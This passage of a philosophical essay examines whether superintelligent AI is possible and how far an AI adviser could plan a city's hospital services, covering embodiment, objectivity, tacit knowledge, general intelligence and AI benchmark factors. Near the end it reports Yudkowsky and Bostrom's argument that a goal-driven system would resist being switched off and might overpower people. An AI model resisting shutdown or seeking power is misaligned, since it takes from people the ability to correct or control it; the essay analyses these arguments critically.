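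Wolfendale (2021), in *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction*, explains how the claim that our bodies make an ability possible gets mixed up with the claim that they limit what we can think. We locate sounds using shortcuts that suit the distance between our ears, but it doesn't follow that our ears limit everything we can think about sound. He also asks whether depending on something means being constituted by it. Someone who can do long division only on paper depends on the paper, but we needn't say that the paper is part of her mind. Even if it were, a whiteboard might do just as well. To rule out artificial minds, a critic would have to show that nothing else could do the body's job.

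Wolfendale's favourite example is a theorem by Stephen Smale, which implies that a sphere can be turned inside out without creasing if its surface may pass through itself. No physical ball can do this, and at first nobody could picture the process. Several mathematicians eventually found a way, including Bernard Morin, who was blind. Wolfendale sees no reason why people, aliens and AIs couldn't work together in the same way. AI has since provided better evidence than he had. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-built proof that a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids flow, can break down in finite time. But mathematics suits his argument especially well because mathematicians can check a proof without touching anything, whereas the council can't check a hospital plan that way.

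*From Maps to Metabolism* rejects substrate independence and concludes that computation alone can't reproduce human intelligence in every area of life. But it accepts that language models can reason, translate and summarise, often as well as competent people. It mainly argues that consciousness requires the right physical processes as well as the right computation. Even if this is true, a computed ambulance route is as good as one a conscious driver works out.

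Portability also has large practical advantages, because an AI can be copied and an experienced hospital manager can't. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, more spending and better algorithms together multiply effective computing power by about ten every year. If that continued for a decade, we could run about ten billion copies of today's AI for each one we can run now.

But copies add less variety than the same number of people. Suppose an AI misjudges the nurses' reasons for leaving with probability 0.1. A majority of 1,000 advisers who made such mistakes independently would almost never be wrong. If 1,000 identical copies read the same records and reason in the same way, they all give the same answer, so the majority is still wrong with probability 0.1. To do better, the copies would have to gather different evidence.

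### Tools, sensors and robots

Whether current systems have the embodiment that critics ask for depends on what the critics think a body is for. Wolfendale distinguishes three roles for a body: it physically realises thought, it lets the thinker affect its surroundings and receive feedback, and it gives the thinker an immediate practical grasp of those surroundings. For example, an experienced pool player feels the ball at the tip of the cue, and a driver knows which gaps the car will fit through without measuring them.

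Every language model runs on physical computers, and models that use tools also get feedback. Genewein and colleagues report that AI has found, validated and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security weaknesses in the Linux operating system. A system doing such work can try something, see whether it fails and try again. Sensors and robots extend this feedback to physical surroundings, and a robot that has practised with an arm may learn to use it without planning every joint movement. It is less clear whether that amounts to the pool player's grasp of the cue.

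A robot's shape and materials can also reduce how much its software has to calculate. A soft gripper closes around a cup without a program calculating the position of every finger. Brock describes this as another form of computation. He holds that digital, mechanical and other forms can all solve the same problems in principle, but that some problems are much easier to solve in one form than in another. On this view, an AI without a suitable body may need far more computing or be too slow, but lacking that body does not by itself make any problem unsolvable.

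None of these additions would satisfy an enactivist who requires lived experience or a body that maintains itself by growing its own parts. But critics who mainly want AI to learn from the results of its actions have less to object to as it gains more ways to act. Some results will still come slowly. Even with a camera in every corridor, the hospital adviser and the council would both have to wait years to find out whether three clinics saved more lives than one hospital.

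## Objectivity, standpoint and local knowledge

Suppose the council waits those years and the clinics do save more lives. A man who lived beside the old hospital and now has to cross the city could accept the figures and still deny that the decision was objective. He and the council may mean different things by "objective". People call a decision objective when it gets the facts right, when it doesn't depend on anyone's point of view, or when everyone it affects could accept it.

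A decision can have any of these qualities without the others. A ward sister who badly wants to keep her job may still forecast the clinics' death rates better than anyone else. Two villages that both want a clinic may agree to toss a coin for it and accept the result without learning anything about either village. A program that assigns clinics in alphabetical order is impartial, but its choices will be poor and villages late in the alphabet won't accept them.

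People mainly expect a superintelligence to be right about the facts. The claim that it could decide from a neutral standpoint is stronger, because it requires a standpoint that belongs to nobody. Many people also hope that everyone would accept recommendations made from such a standpoint.

### Seeing from nowhere

The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave this ideal its usual name in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He describes objectivity as a method in which we step back from our present view of something and form a new one that must also explain the old one. For example, a bather finds the water hot, realises that her hands were cold, and reaches for a thermometer, whose reading even a creature without skin could understand. Nagel thinks we can do something similar in ethics by moving from "my pain is bad for me" to "pain is bad, whoever has it".

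Nagel denies that anyone can complete this process, since whoever steps back is still a particular creature. He also denies that a completed objective account would contain everything. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), he argued that a full physical description of a bat would leave out what the bat's experience is like. He thinks some reasons for action belong to particular people, such as a mother's reason to look after her own child.

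These limits constrain an AI adviser less than one might expect. The AI doesn't need to feel dread to learn that elderly patients dread moving to a new building, and it can include this in its advice. But Nagel's account implies that the AI can't settle how much their dread should count merely by becoming more detached.

Donna Haraway, a historian of science, was harsher in *Situated Knowledges* (1988), calling the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere a "god trick". Even a satellite photograph comes from a camera that somebody designed to record certain wavelengths and pointed at certain places. But Haraway also rejects the relativist view that all perspectives are equally good, which she regards as another way of avoiding responsibility for where one stands. She doesn't think that the powerless are automatically right, either. She wants people to say where they are looking from, so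 that others can question them and combine several partial views.

An AI with no interests of its own would still have a location in Haraway's sense, because its data come from somewhere. If a hospital's managers write thousands of reports and its cleaners write none, the AI will know much more about how the hospital looks to managers than to cleaners. It could correct for this by talking to the cleaners. Haraway's criticism therefore applies to an AI that claims to have no standpoint, but not to one that gathers many standpoints and says which it has used.

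### The all-seeing eye

*Rationality, perception, and the all-seeing eye* (Felin, Koenderink and Krueger, 2016) argues that scientists can also assume a view from nowhere without noticing. Economists used to assume that people knew all their options and chose the best. Simon replied that human rationality is bounded, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman later documented many systematic errors of judgement. But a researcher has to know what the best choice was to say that someone fell short of it. Felin and colleagues argue that Simon and Kahneman stopped assuming that the people in their theories were omniscient, but assumed instead that the scientist was, with an "all-seeing eye".

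They hold instead that what we perceive depends on what kind of creature we are and what question we are asking. A tree is shelter to one animal, food to another and a lookout to a third, and no single description is the true one. Their best-known example is an experiment about a gorilla.

Simons and Chabris (1999), in *Gorillas in our midst*, made 75-second videos in which three players in white and three in black passed basketballs within their own teams. Each viewer counted one team's passes, either all together or with separate counts for bounced and thrown ones. After about 45 seconds, a woman with an open umbrella or a woman in a gorilla suit spent five seconds walking among the players. In some videos everyone looked solid, and in others separate films were superimposed so that people looked transparent. The two teams, two counting tasks, two intruders and two kinds of video made 16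 combinations. The researchers tested 228 people and excluded 36, mostly because they knew of the effect or had lost count, leaving 12 for each combination.

Of these 192 viewers, 54% noticed the intruder. They noticed the woman with the umbrella more often (65%) than the gorilla (44%), and viewers with the easier counting task were more likely to notice the intruder (64%) than those with the harder one (45%). In a separate test, the gorilla stopped, faced the camera and thumped its chest, and six of 12 viewers still missed it.

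Kahneman concluded that people can be "blind to the obvious". Felin and colleagues reply that the gorilla is obvious only to someone who is looking for it or isn't busy looking for something else. They consider missing it "a success, given the task at hand". The researchers could as easily have asked about the players' hair or the two large letters painted on the wall.

One of the original results supports them. Viewers who followed the black team noticed the black gorilla 58% of the time, and those who followed the white team only 27%, so what people were watching for did affect what else they saw. But the people who saw an intruder did not count much worse, as they should have if counting well depended on missing it. Simons and Chabris found that the correlation between noticing and miscounting averaged only 0.15, so one accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other.

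Some omissions are also failures by almost anyone's standard. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes a simulated traffic stop in which about 58% of police trainees, and a third of experienced officers, failed to notice a gun on the car's dashboard. Spotting a gun wasn't part of their stated task, but an officer who missed one would be unlikely to call the stop a success.

People may also take in more than they report. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) describes five experiments with about 25,000 people. In one, people judged which arm of a cross was longer while an unexpected red line appeared to one side. Afterwards, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. When these people were asked which side the line had been on, 63.6% were right, whereas guessing would give 50%. This could mean that about 27% of them knew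 and the rest guessed, or that many of them had a faint impression. So a further question can recover some of what people took in, even if their task didn't mention it.

### Whose standard of error?

*Mind, rationality, and cognition* (Chater, Felin and colleagues, 2017) collects seven commentaries on the all-seeing eye and a reply. The psychologist David Funder objects that a detached observer could watch the gorilla and then replay the video to count the passes. He argues that Felin and colleagues must have looked at the scene in several ways, or they couldn't have listed what the viewers missed. He also worries that if all readings of a scene are equally good, science has no truth to get closer to.

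Felin and colleagues answer that they believe in facts, but that every scene has far too many of them. They imagine a murder in a lecture hall. Detectives could record seating plans, cigar butts, bank accounts and text messages forever, but they couldn't tell from any of these alone whether it was evidence. They need a suspicion about what happened before they can tell which facts to collect. This is the problem of relevance again, and trained networks have already weakened the claim that only a living thing could solve it. An AI could also pursue a thousand suspicions at once, though it would still have to choose which ones to pursue.

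Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford, who study reasoning, make a more damaging objection. They identify the all-seeing eye with Nagel's view from nowhere, and point out that many tests of rationality can be applied without it. Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea, tea to milk, and milk to coffee. Starting with coffee, he will pay a small fee to swap it for milk, another to swap the milk for tea, and a third to swap the tea for coffee. He now has the drink he started with and less money. We can see that something is wrong with his preferences without knowing which drink is best, because they conflict.

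Keith Stanovich, another psychologist, adds that most people who have just broken such rules endorse them once researchers explain them. The standard is then their own rather than one a scientist has imposed on them.

As these replies show, an AI could give the council useful impartial advice by pointing out that its priorities contradict one another, without taking a side on any of them. But if one council consistently puts old people first and another consistently puts children first, neither can be exploited like the coffee drinker, and a consistency test gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

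### Knowledge that is hard to collect

A planner who knew exactly what everybody wanted would still need to know a great deal about the city. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that running an economy looks like an optimisation problem only if we assume that one mind already has all the data. Much of what matters is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", and many people each hold a little of it. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by finding cargo for half-empty steamers. Statistics can't convey such knowledge to a planner, because they lump together things that differ in place and quality.

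Hayek thought prices let people use this knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine fails, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without needing to know about the mine.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." We recognise a friend's face among thousands but can't say how. Cyclists stay upright by steering towards the side they are falling to, and at half the speed they must turn four times as sharply for the same lean. Hardly any of them could state this rule, and learning it wouldn't teach a beginner to ride.

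In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes what happens when officials act without such knowledge. Foresters in Prussia and Saxony replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of Norway spruce, which were easy to count and sell. The first crop did very well, but later crops grew poorly, partly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil fertile. Scott also describes protests in which Paris taxi drivers brought traffic to a standstill by obeying every regulation. Traffic normally flowed because drivers knew which rules to bend. Scott thought big companies simplified in the same way as states, so he didn't share Hayek's confidence in markets.

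All three were writing about human planners, who had clerks, forms and maps. An AI could talk to every nurse after every shift and revise its plan by the next morning. Computers now learn to recognise faces from examples, although nobody has told them how people do it, so a machine may also be able to learn other things people can't explain by watching them. Scott's foresters counted only timber because they couldn't keep track of everything else, but an AI could track the beetles and the soil too. The argument that no central system could gather enough local knowledge is much weaker than it was in 1945.

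People don't always want to tell a planner what they know. A farmer who expects the council to pay him for his field has a reason to exaggerate its value, and a nurse may not report a sensible shortcut that breaks a rule. An AI planner would have to earn their trust or find ways to check what they told it. An AI that learned about a hospital by listening on every ward would be far from detached, because it would know the hospital much as the staff do, by being there.

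Some of the facts a planner needs don't exist yet. If patients already avoid a certain staircase, an AI could find this out even if nobody has written it down. But suppose the council wants to know how many of its 50 nurses would stay for an extra $3,000 a year. Most of them have never thought about it and will decide after they receive the offer, talk to their families and hear what their colleagues are doing. In a 1968 lecture, Hayek described competition as a way of discovering facts that nobody would otherwise know. It works this way partly because people form their plans in response to what others offer them.

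The AI can still forecast how many nurses will stay. If 60% accepted similar offers elsewhere, it might predict that 30 will stay, and it might well be right. So knowledge that people create by acting can be predictable, but the AI can't simply collect it, and the way the council makes the offer may change how many nurses accept.

### Forecasts that people react to

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) call an AI solipsistic if its developers treat the world as a fixed source of feedback. The developers assume that the world will keep behaving as it did in the training data, whatever the AI does. They also treat people and other machines as objects to predict, even though those people and machines may change their plans in response to the AI.

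In the standard mathematics of such systems, *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* will turn situation *s* into situation *s*′. Training treats this probability as fixed. But once people know the AI's policy π, its rule for choosing actions, they adapt to it, and the probability becomes *P*_π(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), which depends on the policy. Trivedi and colleagues argue that the more aggressively an AI exploits a pattern in people's behaviour, the more reason they have to change that behaviour, so the AI's success undermines itself.

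Suppose 70 patients go to the city's east clinic every Monday and 30 go to the west clinic. An AI studies the records and tells everyone that the west clinic will be quiet. If 50 patients switch, the west clinic gets 80 and the east clinic gets 20. The forecast would have been right on every previous Monday, but it changes the outcome it predicts, as the forecast of the nurses' resignations did.

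A better AI would foresee this and advise only 20 patients to switch, which gives each clinic 50. But suppose an insurance company has an equally good AI, which advises 20 other patients to switch. The clinics end up with 30 and 70. If each AI expects the other to act, neither does anything and the queues stay as they were. The two could move ten patients each, or one could move all 20, but studying the patients more closely won't tell them which arrangement to adopt, so they have to settle on one together. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" for the process by which people and machines settle on one of several workable arrangements.

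One reply is that a superintelligence could predict everyone's reactions, including those of other AIs. Trivedi and colleagues answer that there are no records of a world with the new system in it, that people will also react to the predictions, and that behaviour can combine in an enormous number of ways. These are reasons to expect mistakes, but people face the same difficulties, and an AI could still predict reactions much better than a council does.

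They also cite Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence as an example of solipsistic assumptions, which isn't quite fair. The measure allows what the environment does next to depend on everything the agent has done so far, so it includes cities in which patients gradually learn to distrust the AI. It leaves out a rival as powerful as AIXI, because AIXI isn't computable.

Trivedi and colleagues have stronger evidence that machines can do well individually but badly together. They mention studies in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without communicating. They also imagine a hospital where young radiologists learn from an AI's annotations and older ones lose their skills through lack of practice. The doctors then confirm the AI's suggestions, including its mistakes, and the AI learns from these confirmations as if they showed it was right. A more intelligent system might notice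 this, but it would need independent evidence to correct the mistakes.

They also argue that, even if the AI's predictions were perfect, people in an open society must be able to challenge important decisions, contribute what they know and demand reasons. They regard this requirement as a limit on which solutions are permissible, rather than as a benefit to weigh against efficiency. Residents who had no say over the hospital might therefore reject a plan that was right about all the facts. The requirement restricts what an AI may do by itself, but it doesn't show that the AI is less intelligent than its designers think. A council could also satisfy much of it by publishing the AI's plan, hearing objections and voting on it.

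### Reckoning and judgment

Even if the AI only advises, the council needs to know how far to rely on it. The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith addressed this in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He used "reckoning" for the calculation computers excel at, including what trained networks do, and "judgment" for dispassionate thought that suits the situation and rests on ethical commitment and responsibility. Someone who exercises judgment knows that a description of the world may differ from the world, and cares about getting the world right.

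Suppose the hospital's figures show patients going home two days earlier than last year, which is an improvement by the council's measure. A good doctor might suspect that the wards are sending people home too soon, visit a few of them, and tell the council that its measure no longer shows how patients are doing. On Smith's account, what matters is that she holds herself answerable to the patients, and the figures are useful to her only as far as she can learn about the patients from them.

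An AI can be trained to make the same check. It could compare the dates with readmissions, telephone the patients and warn the council. In many cases, the systems that Yang and colleagues tested already discovered that a customer had asked for the wrong thing. Smith could reply that the AI doesn't care whether the patients recover, and so has no commitment to keep checking in situations unlike those it has learned from. This would be a weakness if such systems stopped checking when it mattered. If they kept checking as reliably as good doctors do, their advice might be no worse, and the remaining difference would be in what the AI is like and whether it can bear responsibility.

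Smith, who was writing before the current language models, thought that existing methods wouldn't produce judgment, but he didn't claim that no machine could ever have it. He also feared that people impressed by reckoning would use it where they needed judgment, and would gradually come to expect only reckoning from one another.

### Who may set the problem

Rittel and Webber observed that many people are entitled to judge a plan. Excellent judgment wouldn't by itself entitle an AI to decide what the city's problem was. Leaders of AI companies argued about a much larger version of this question in November 2026.

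In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes Claude, think people will, and in many cases should, hand decisions over to superintelligent AI. The article framed the debate as whether people should step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned against losing "agency and control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

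Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will". He said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He also accused his rivals of taking "vibes-based" positions (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). The Straits Times pointed out that Amodei had not addressed his own earlier remarks on the subject.

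All three main figures publicly opposed letting AI govern, though Amodei wanted to give it more freedom in particular tasks. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), which reprints an Axios report, quotes his examples of "AI driving a car, designing a cancer drug, or writing software end-to-end". He called this "clearly desirable in many cases" and said it would save many lives, but he also saw reasons to slow or stop some uses.

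Bostrom's principle of deference calls for accepting a superintelligence's beliefs, but the employees, as Mills reports their view, would also let it make decisions. Amodei responds by appealing to legitimacy, without denying that a superintelligence might know better. People can value legitimacy even when it leads to a worse result, as they do when they accept that a city may elect a mediocre mayor.

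The distinction between governing and carrying out a task is clear enough for cancer drugs. Designing a drug is a task, and deciding which patients the public will pay to treat is part of governing. The failing hospital is harder to classify. If the council asks for the plan that saves the most lives, including those in the villages, over 20 years for $80 million, it has defined the problem and given the AI a task. If it asks only what to do about the hospital, the AI must decide whether to count the villages and whether to look 20 years ahead. The council can still vote on the plan, but the AI will already have made some of the political choices.

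The council could instead ask for several versions. The AI might report that refurbishment saves more lives, that clinics save more per dollar, and that cheaper housing would do most to keep the nurses, and let the residents choose among these aims. It would still choose which versions to show them, so the residents would also need a way to propose others and have the AI work those out as carefully.

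## General intelligence as one ability, and what arguments about superintelligence need from it

To work out those versions, the AI would need to be good at medicine, accounting, housing policy and guessing what residents will accept. If intelligence is one ability, a system that excels at mathematics and programming will probably be good at these too. If it is several separate abilities, the council has to check each one. Many people who fear or hope for superintelligence also assume that intelligence is one ability when they argue that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be powerful.

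### Doubts about a single ability

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, creator of the Keras neural network software, denied that general intelligence exists. He called intelligence "situational". He argued that a human brain in an octopus's body might never learn to control eight arms, and that children who grow up in the wild can't learn language later. A gifted person 10,000 years ago had nothing to read and few hard problems to practise on. Chollet concluded that engineers can't make a system ever more intelligent by improving only its brain, just as a factory can't raise its output by speeding up only the conveyor belt.

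Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He agreed that no mind works independently of its surroundings, but argued that some minds cope with many more kinds of surroundings than others. People can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't, because the methods people use to learn about the Earth work there too. He also expected that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, as they have learned to fly aeroplanes.

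Chollet's examples mostly show that people need particular surroundings to develop their intelligence. It doesn't follow that they can use it only in those surroundings. A child has to hear people talk to learn a language, but can later use it to discuss distant stars.

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence separately from skill. A system's intelligence is its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the new tasks differ from the practice. If two trainees start with the same knowledge and learn to read X-rays equally well, one after 500 images and the other after 50,000, the first is more intelligent by this definition. The definition gives a scale only after someone has chosen the range of tasks.

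By this standard, a highly skilled AI may not be very intelligent. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. By July, Epoch AI had seen little evidence that the models learned from experience. They may do better at other games, but a hospital adviser that kept repeating its mistakes would be a poor adviser even if it knew a great deal when it started.

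Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a later post in which Chollet compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder. A ball can't be rounder than a perfect sphere, and Chollet thinks there is also a limit to how efficiently any system can turn experience into skill. That limit on efficiency is not a limit on skill. Suppose the best possible learner needs 400 X-rays where the better trainee needed 500. A machine can't be much more efficient than she is, but it could become more skilled by studying millions of X-rays while she studies thousands.

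Kevin Kelly (2017), the founding executive editor of *Wired*, attacks the idea of a scale more directly in *The AI Cargo Cult*. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which few people could do. He also thinks human minds are specialised and that AI minds will be too, in different ways.

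The philosopher of mind Tim Crane gives another reason for rejecting a scale of intelligence. He told Arnold (2026), in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, that intelligence is an evaluative concept, like morality or rationality. We call actions and thoughts intelligent when they are done well, and what counts as doing well depends on the situation. Someone who is bad at logic may understand other people very well. Crane accepts that scientists can study particular human capacities, but he denies that there is a scale with a philosopher at the top and a bacterium at the bottom. He concludes that there is no such thing as Bostrom's superintelligence.

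That conclusion goes too far. "Good at chess" is evaluative too, and we can still rank chess players. One system can also be better than another at everything even without a single scale, as Yudkowsky's domain-by-domain definition allows. Suppose adviser A scores 9 for diagnosis and 3 for persuasion, and adviser B scores 5 and 6. A has the higher average if both skills count equally (6 to 5.5), but B does if persuasion counts double (about 5.7 to 5). An adviser that scores 10 and 8 beats them both however we weight the skills. Bostrom's definition requires only this kind of superiority, in virtually all domains.

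In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and say it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. They argue that there are so many of both that any method of combining them into one number is arbitrary. A system might score 3.56 under one model and very differently under another that is equally plausible. They don't rule out superintelligence, but they think it much more likely that AI will far exceed us in many domains while still making mistakes that few people would make. They also warn against judging such a system by one silly mistake, since optical illusions fool people too.

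### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, two prominent AI researchers argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said in a podcast that the concept was "complete BS". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His example was chess, which he said "we suck" at because we can't remember enough positions to search through the possible moves.

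Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in what it learns, as the no-free-lunch theorem suggests. But he held that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, so in theory they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he thought it amazing that humans, who evolved to hunt and gather, had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

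LeCun and three colleagues responded two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They consider two reasons for calling people general. One is that an educated adult can do many different things. They answer that these are the things human beings needed to survive, such as moving around and recognising objects. The other is that people can specialise in anything. They answer that Magnus Carlsen has specialised in chess as successfully as anyone, but programmers can now easily write a program that plays much better, so he is good at chess only by human standards. They add that even if brains are roughly Turing machines, people have so little time, memory and attention that they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

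Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines gives his argument little support. A home computer from 1980 could also compute anything computable if it had unlimited time and memory, but somebody would have to write all its programs. People seem general because they learn so many things within an ordinary lifetime.

But the fact that people can learn only a sliver of all possible rules doesn't support LeCun's argument much either. Suppose a doctor has to answer yes or no from 50 yes-or-no facts about a patient. Those facts can combine in 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion, ways, and a rule could give either answer for each combination. Nearly all these rules follow no pattern, so a doctor could learn one only by memorising about a million billion answers. No doctor needs to, because illnesses do follow patterns. So people could be unable to learn nearly all possible rules and still learn a very wide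 range of useful ones.

A blog post, *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022), makes a similar point about physical fitness. The basketball player LeBron James would presumably be better at juggling than the blogger if both practised for a day. If we measured fitness by performance at an average position in the solar system, everyone would score zero, but James would still be fitter than the blogger in the ordinary sense. So an ability can be general without being universal, and without matching specialists at their own tasks. A family doctor, for example, is a generalist even though a surgeon operates better and a radiologist reads X-rays better.

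Goldfeder and colleagues propose that researchers should aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead. Such a system could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and could learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns. Despite their paper's title, this is a very broad ability, and a system with it would meet most definitions of superintelligence once it had finished learning. They also don't specify what makes a task useful, so it is unclear which tasks outside human ability the system has to learn.

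They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones because resources are limited, and think that different AIs should fold proteins and laundry. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins so well because it was designed to do that. But they allow that a single system could match the specialists by passing each task to a specialised part of itself. The council might therefore get good advice from a team of specialist programs, if something first worked out which parts of the hospital's trouble were medical, financial or about housing. This framing is hard to assign to any one specialist.

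### What AI test scores have in common

Psychologists faced the same question about people. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single general factor, *g*, to explain it. Researchers now look for such a factor in the scores of AI models on benchmarks, or standard tests. A common method is to find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. If there are *k* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, this component accounts for a share of

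(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

of the variation. With five unrelated tests, *r* is 0 and the share is 20%. With five perfectly correlated tests, it is 100%.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied the method to 19 models and five tests, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, harder mathematics, programming and science. One component accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with 40 to 60% in typical studies of people. Part of this share comes from newer models doing better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell to 77%, which is what the formula gives for the average correlation of 0.71 that remained.

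Other studies have found different shares. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used scores for 591 models on 12 tests. Their general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a larger and more varied set of tests, and its first component captures about half of the variation. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning), but used far fewer models. Krakauer also found that the share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when developers began training models to reason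 at length. The later group contained only four models, so this is weak evidence that AI is becoming more specialised.

These correlations give the council some reason to expect that a model with high scores on many tests will do well on another test of the same kind. They don't show that one ability produces the scores. Rich hospitals tend to have better scanners and better kitchens, but buying a scanner doesn't improve the food. Similarly, AI companies may be paying separately for improvements in mathematics, programming and science. Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" explanation. The "deep" explanation, in which a single underlying ability improves everything, would produce roughly the same scores.

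Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent explanation in a smaller second component. It named this component "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. These models were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but worse at vision and some advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on programming, and the models' other abilities hadn't improved to the same extent.

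The size of the general factor also depends on which tests and models are included. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings that different benchmarks give, but warns that including very old and very new models raises such figures. Almost any test will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one. A test that every model fails completely adds no variation, so it can't affect the factor. Models could therefore show a large general factor even if none of them could do a whole class of tasks.

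It also doesn't show how models compare with people, who aren't in the data. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a general factor among 156 models but then gave ten models simple psychological tests. In one, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid reopening boxes known to be empty. Although each model could see a record of all its moves, several scored close to zero on the harder picture version, while people averaged 0.88 without a record. GPT-5's score on one picture version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added text with no new information. A hospital adviser could likewise handle reports very well and floor plans poorly.

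The scores also don't measure how much more able one model is than another. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares Epoch AI's combined index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't really the same as the step from 115 to 130. The designers' modelling assumptions determine the spacing between scores. A graph of such an index can show which models are ahead, but not that AI has become twice as intelligent.

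### From superior intelligence to superior power

A common argument about the dangers of superintelligence goes as follows:

1. Engineers can build a system that is far more intelligent than people.
2. An agent that is far more intelligent than its rivals is far better at getting what it wants.
3. The system will have goals, and these may conflict with what people want.
4. So in a conflict, the system would probably win.

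LeCun disputes the third step because he thinks a system can be intelligent without wanting to dominate anyone. Yudkowsky and Bostrom would reply that a system needn't want to dominate anyone to resist being switched off. One that only wanted to count grains of sand might still resist, because being switched off would stop it from counting.

Chollet disputes the second step in his essay. He argues that if intelligence gave people proportional power, those with the highest IQs would solve problems everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world, but they mostly lead fairly ordinary lives. He thinks an AI with a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more than a clever person does today.

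Yudkowsky replies that people's brains are too similar for this comparison to tell us much. Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's. Yudkowsky compares humans with chimpanzees to show what a large difference does. The cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but it would be a mistake to infer that no human can. He also argues that a much more intelligent system might defeat us by methods we wouldn't recognise. Someone shown the design of an air conditioner in 1517 wouldn't have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because it depends on a relation between temperature and pressure that nobody then knew.

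Chollet has a good answer to the comparison with chimpanzees. People had brains much like ours for tens of thousands of years before they had writing, and to reach the Moon they needed many generations of accumulated tools and knowledge as well as those brains. But chimpanzees had just as long and accumulated far less, so the difference in brains mattered too. An AI also doesn't have to repeat this history, because it can read what people have written and use the machines they have built. If much of human intelligence is in our books and computers, as Chollet says, a machine with access to them starts with a great advantage.

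Yudkowsky also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that played the board game Go against itself and became far better than any human in three days. He accepts that any learner needs some experience, but points out that an AI may need days of it where people need decades. This is true of Go because the rules are exact and a computer can play millions of games. An AI can't run a million copies of the city to see which hospital plan works, and a simulation is only as good as its designers' knowledge of the city.

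Yudkowsky also has an example for the objection that people could outnumber a machine. Garry Kasparov once won a game of chess against thousands of people who coordinated on an online forum. Many minds evidently don't add up to one much greater mind. But choosing a chess move is hard to divide among thousands of people, whereas a government can have some people guard the power stations while others trace payments.

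### Does the argument use two kinds of intelligence?

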